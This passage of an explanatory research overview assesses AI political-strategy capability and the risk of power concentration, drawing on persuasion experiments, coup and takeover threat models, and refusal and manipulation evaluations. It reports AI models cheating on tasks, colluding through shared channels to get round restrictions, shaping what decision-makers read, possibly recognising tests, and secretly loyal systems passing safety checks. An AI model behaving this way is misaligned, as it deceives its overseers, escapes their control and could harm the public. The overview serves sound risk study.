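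Making many claims may work better on a member of the public than on a finance minister with her own advisers. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested.

The AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after discussing a policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

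Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by about 14 points. The minimum wage advertisement failed to display, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of 6 points from an earlier study. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, and they compared a whole conversation with a video of at most a minute. Campaigns may also find it harder to reach people with chatbots, because they can show a video to people who didn't seek it out but can't make them hold a conversation.

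*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Some were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, but the same limit would apply in ordinary use, because most people don't spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot.

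Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a reasonable argument against expecting chatbots to swing elections on their own, but it is less relevant to private negotiations. A party leader who has agreed to a meeting is already paying attention, and outsiders would rarely find out that a model had helped the other side prepare.

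### How far the results carry over to politics

Diplomacy leaves out much of what makes politics difficult. Everyone can see the whole board, the rules never change, and players discover a broken promise within a turn. Each player also knows from the start who the other six are, whereas a political strategist may first have to find out whose support a bill depends on, such as a committee chair or a farmers' union. Only one player can win outright, so every alliance has a reason to end, but real parties can share a victory and may have to work together for decades.

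The persuasion trials avoid some of these limits. Participants are real people with their own opinions, they can say anything, and the model doesn't know them in advance. The field experiment also lasted weeks, and the follow-up to Hackenburg's study lasted months. In both cases, AI looked much less powerful over the longer period than in the immediate results.

But the trials also leave out bargaining. Participants have no votes to trade, no colleagues to answer to and no better offers from rivals. A participant who becomes 10 points more favourable to a housing law doesn't risk losing a seat, as a legislator might by voting for it. The model only has to persuade one stranger at a time, so the trials don't test whether it can make a concession to farmers without causing six government members to rebel.

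An evaluator therefore can't add a good Diplomacy score to a good persuasion score and conclude that a model is good at political strategy. The persuasion results do show that the best models can argue well enough in text that an evaluator shouldn't count on clumsy messages to keep a model harmless. Diplomacy would be a more informative test if current models played against people, with several prompts and some games in which the models couldn't send messages. If a model won far more often when it could send messages, that would be good evidence that it can build useful alliances, at least when it knows the rules and the players. An evaluator would learn very little from a low score against small AI models with one basic prompt.

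## Judging whether the capability could lead to power

Almost anyone in politics could use a model that gives good advice on coalitions, and most of them are no threat to democracy. To judge the danger, an evaluator has to ask who would use the model, what else they would need and who could stop them.

### What a test score leaves out

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares reaching a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder. Each actor starts with some of the rungs, such as money, staff, legal authority or an audience, and AI can add others. A general might therefore reach the top with help from a model that would still leave a student near the bottom.

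In politics, the people best able to act on advice often have good advice already. A prime minister has votes, officials and a press office, but she also has experienced strategists, so the uplift from a model (how much better she does with it than without it) may be small. A student would get much better advice than before but couldn't act on it. The uplift is probably largest for someone who has authority but can't safely ask people for help. For example, a defence minister who wants to cancel an election can't discuss it with the party's usual strategists, because any of them might tell the press.

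CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. This is a good reason not to worry much about the student, but it is less reassuring about the minister, who already has an audience and may only need to win over twenty people in private.

Those twenty people may have AI advisers too. Suppose the government and the opposition use the same model in the fight over the housing law. The government's copy recommends the milk subsidy. The opposition's copy predicts this and recommends offering the farmers more, while the farmers' copy recommends waiting for both bids. The government ends up roughly where it would have been without AI, but with a larger subsidy to pay. If only the government has the model, nobody else anticipates the offer.

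### Seizing power with an obedient AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument about misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and many officials to keep the government running, so a coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

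"AI-Enabled Coups" lists three risk factors. The first is AI that is loyal to a single leader, such as a president who replaces soldiers and officials with systems that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal. The second is secret loyalty, where someone at an AI company trains systems to serve that person while appearing to serve everyone. The systems pass their safety tests, spread through the government and the army, and later act on that person's behalf. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI far better than anyone else's at weapons development, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning.

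Political strategy is most directly relevant to exclusive access, because it is one of the skills the group would have and its opponents would lack. With loyal AI, political strategy matters more early on than later. A president needs allies to get an army of obedient robots, since a legislature has to pay for the robots and generals have to accept them, but once he has the army he no longer needs many allies.

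Exclusive access matters more than the capability itself because, as with the milk subsidy, the advantage depends on what the other side has. The leading AI companies are currently only a few months apart, but in *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the same lead could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. For example, if some measure of capability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead is 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the same company is ahead by a factor of eight.

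Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside organisation would have to check that they complied. Governments could also try to keep several companies at the same level, but she notes that a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe.

Selling the best models to everyone makes more sense for political strategy than for biology, because an opposition party can use political advice to defend itself, while advice on making a pathogen doesn't protect people from others who have the same advice. The political defence is still far from perfect, since one side may command the army, and company staff might be able to use a version of the model that refuses nothing.

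In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would therefore put the risk from such a future at about 12%.

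Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and to a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice the danger and stop it.

These numbers are mostly guesses, since nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. Forethought's newsletter published them, so they aren't independent of the coup report. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total. Political strategy seems most important for the alliance between a president and an AI company, since each would need the other and could betray it. An autocracy could overtake the democracies mainly by building better AI.

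A small group might gain power without a coup. Hadshar described a scenario to 80,000 Hours in which elections continue and voters, who are getting richer, choose whichever candidate offers them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This would be harder to stop than a coup, because there would be no single day when soldiers could refuse an order. It also depends more on political strategy, since the oligarchs would have to keep the support of politicians and one another for years.

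### Keeping power

Dictators need police, censors and officials, but capable subordinates are best placed to overthrow them, so rulers often promote loyal but mediocre people instead and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) discusses a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help a ruler monitor disloyal subordinates or replace them.

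China monitored officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The system was good at finding corruption, but its supporters also needed the political skill to keep enough officials on their side.

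The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this would free a ruler from depending on people, because engineers would have to maintain the AI and the ruler couldn't check their work. During a coup, the engineers could delay warnings or change what the ruler saw.

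Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June, a US export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Dependence on engineers and foreign companies is a serious obstacle now, but it would shrink if AI could maintain itself and more countries could build it.

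Feldstein and Joshi argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI has made repression affordable for many more governments. The average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They think AI is a big factor in the rise, but governments also expanded censorship and internet shutdowns, so the scores don't show how much of it AI caused.

They also argue that technology helps citizens resist. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and opened new channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used phones and social media to force their leaders from office. These are examples of better communication and provide little evidence about AI. A protest movement could benefit from a good political strategist, because it often has to hold together groups that agree on little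 except removing the leader. But a dictator may be able to decide which models the protesters can use.

### Whether models refuse to help

A would-be dictator also needs a model that will cooperate. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarians. The scenarios included requests to build surveillance systems, spread disinformation and use a company's data to find its critics. The six levels of difficulty ranged from direct requests to routine coding tasks in which the surrounding code made the authoritarian purpose obvious. AI models graded the answers out of 5, with no model grading its own, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

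Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the request came over several turns, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied. On the coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose, and Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

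Hall ran the tests in March 2026, so newer models may behave differently, and he had not yet compared the AI grades with human ones. Most of the examples he describes involve tools of repression. One example closer to political strategy is a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernise the courts. Grok complied, but Hall measured only whether models helped. A model that complies might still produce a plan that no parliament would pass.

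Refusals are also a weaker safeguard for political strategy than for most dangerous requests. The whip's question about the milk subsidy is legitimate, but someone planning to seize power could ask many like it. Hall makes a similar point about requests to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest officials. And if the leader of an AI company changed a private copy of the model to obey the leader's orders, no test of the public version would detect the change.

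### How a misaligned AI could gain power

A misaligned AI would start without an army, a party or legal authority. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that could help such an AI achieve its goals. Two of them, strategizing and social manipulation, together come close to political strategy. With them, an AI could outmanoeuvre intelligent opponents, recruit human supporters and persuade states to do what it wanted.

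Joseph Carlsmith turned the broader worry into a list of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give a more recent version. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will become much better than people at the skills that bring power, including political strategy.
2. Companies will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, because such systems are useful.
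3. Some of these systems will have goals that their developers didn't intend.
4. Some of the systems with unintended goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. They will gain so much power that people can't take it back.

People who accept this general argument disagree widely about how large the risk is. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six similar premises and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

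Premise 5 depends on political strategy more than the other premises do. Carlsmith gave his version of it a 40% chance, assuming the earlier premises were true. If skill at winning people over raised that to 80%, his original overall estimate would double to about 10%. But an AI with the goals its developers intended would not be a threat of this kind, however politically skilled it was.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute premise 1, at least for skills that matter in politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

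The results since then don't refute either prediction, but they make both look less likely to hold. In the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament, the best bots matched professional forecasters but did not beat them, and many of the questions weren't about geopolitics. AI beat elite debaters at changing people's opinions, but people give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy in a survey. The donation experiment is stronger evidence, because the AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to give up money, but giving a few pence to charity is very different from acting against your own interests.

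Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI that only matched the best human strategists could be dangerous, because thousands of copies of it could each advise a different politician and coordinate their advice.

Cotra describes one way that premise 5 could come true. Countries come to rely on AI for defence, because nothing else can protect them from other countries' AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned, they might form an alliance, much as players do in Diplomacy, against both governments and the people they were supposed to protect. They might do this even if they have different goals.

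There is some early evidence that AI systems will cooperate to get around restrictions. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, but within days the models recreated their communication channel. They later used it in the attack on Hugging Face. But these models belonged to one company, and cooperation between the AI systems of rival armies would probably be much harder.

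### How much force it would need

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three ways an AI could overcome the world's armed forces. It could take control of their weapons, build its own or convince them not to fight. Human allies would help with all of these. Leaders who trusted the AI might put it in charge of weapons, workers might build weapons for it, and a president might order the army to stand down.

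An AI with enough allies might need little force, just as elected politicians don't have to defeat the army before they can command it. Suppose a cabinet has relied for years on an AI that has always given good advice. The AI could gain authority through a series of laws that each looked reasonable, and by the time anyone objected, soldiers would be protecting it under lawful orders.

Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, thinks a military takeover is very unlikely. The US has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which generally isn't connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The military also changes slowly. For example, its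 nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

He accepts that a superintelligent AI might overcome any one of the obstacles, but argues that it is unlikely to overcome them all. If there were five obstacles and the AI had a 50% chance of overcoming each, it would have about a 3% chance of overcoming all five.

That calculation assumes the obstacles are independent, but one powerful ally could weaken several at once. A president who trusted the AI could push the army to adopt autonomous weapons and replace generals who objected. If the president's support raised the chance of overcoming each obstacle to 80%, the chance of overcoming all of them would be 33%. The changes would still take years, giving other people time to notice, and soldiers might disobey an order to stand down. Steckler's argument is strong against a sudden takeover by an AI acting alone, but weaker against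 a gradual one with help from people in government.

### Whether models manipulate decision-makers

An AI adviser with its own goals could influence a decision by choosing what the decision-maker reads. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested for seven categories of misbehaviour, including this one, by giving 1,052 AI-written scenarios to 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. This category, "influence operations", covers models that shape the information they give to human decision-makers in order to serve their own objectives.

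Each scenario had its own checklists of warning signs, one for the model's answer and one for its written reasoning. Another AI model filled them in. The researchers gave stronger signs more weight and counted a scenario as a detection if the score was above 0.3. On a list of ten equally weighted signs, a detection would require at least four.

Across all categories, detection rates ranged from 14% for GLM-5 to 73% for Qwen3-235B. Influence operations were the most widespread problem, with rates from 18% for GLM-5 to 85% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7.

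We can't infer from these rates how often a model would mislead a real minister. The prompts gave the model a role, often one with competing incentives, so it may have been playing that part. No officials read the answers, so a clumsy attempt at manipulation could count as much as a convincing one. Human experts also rated the scenarios as less effective than AI judges did (2.3 out of 3, compared with 2.9).

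The large improvement between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 may mean that the newer model is better aligned, or that it is better at recognising a test. Kumarage and colleagues found the lowest detection rates in the scenarios designed to probe whether models notice they are being evaluated, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.
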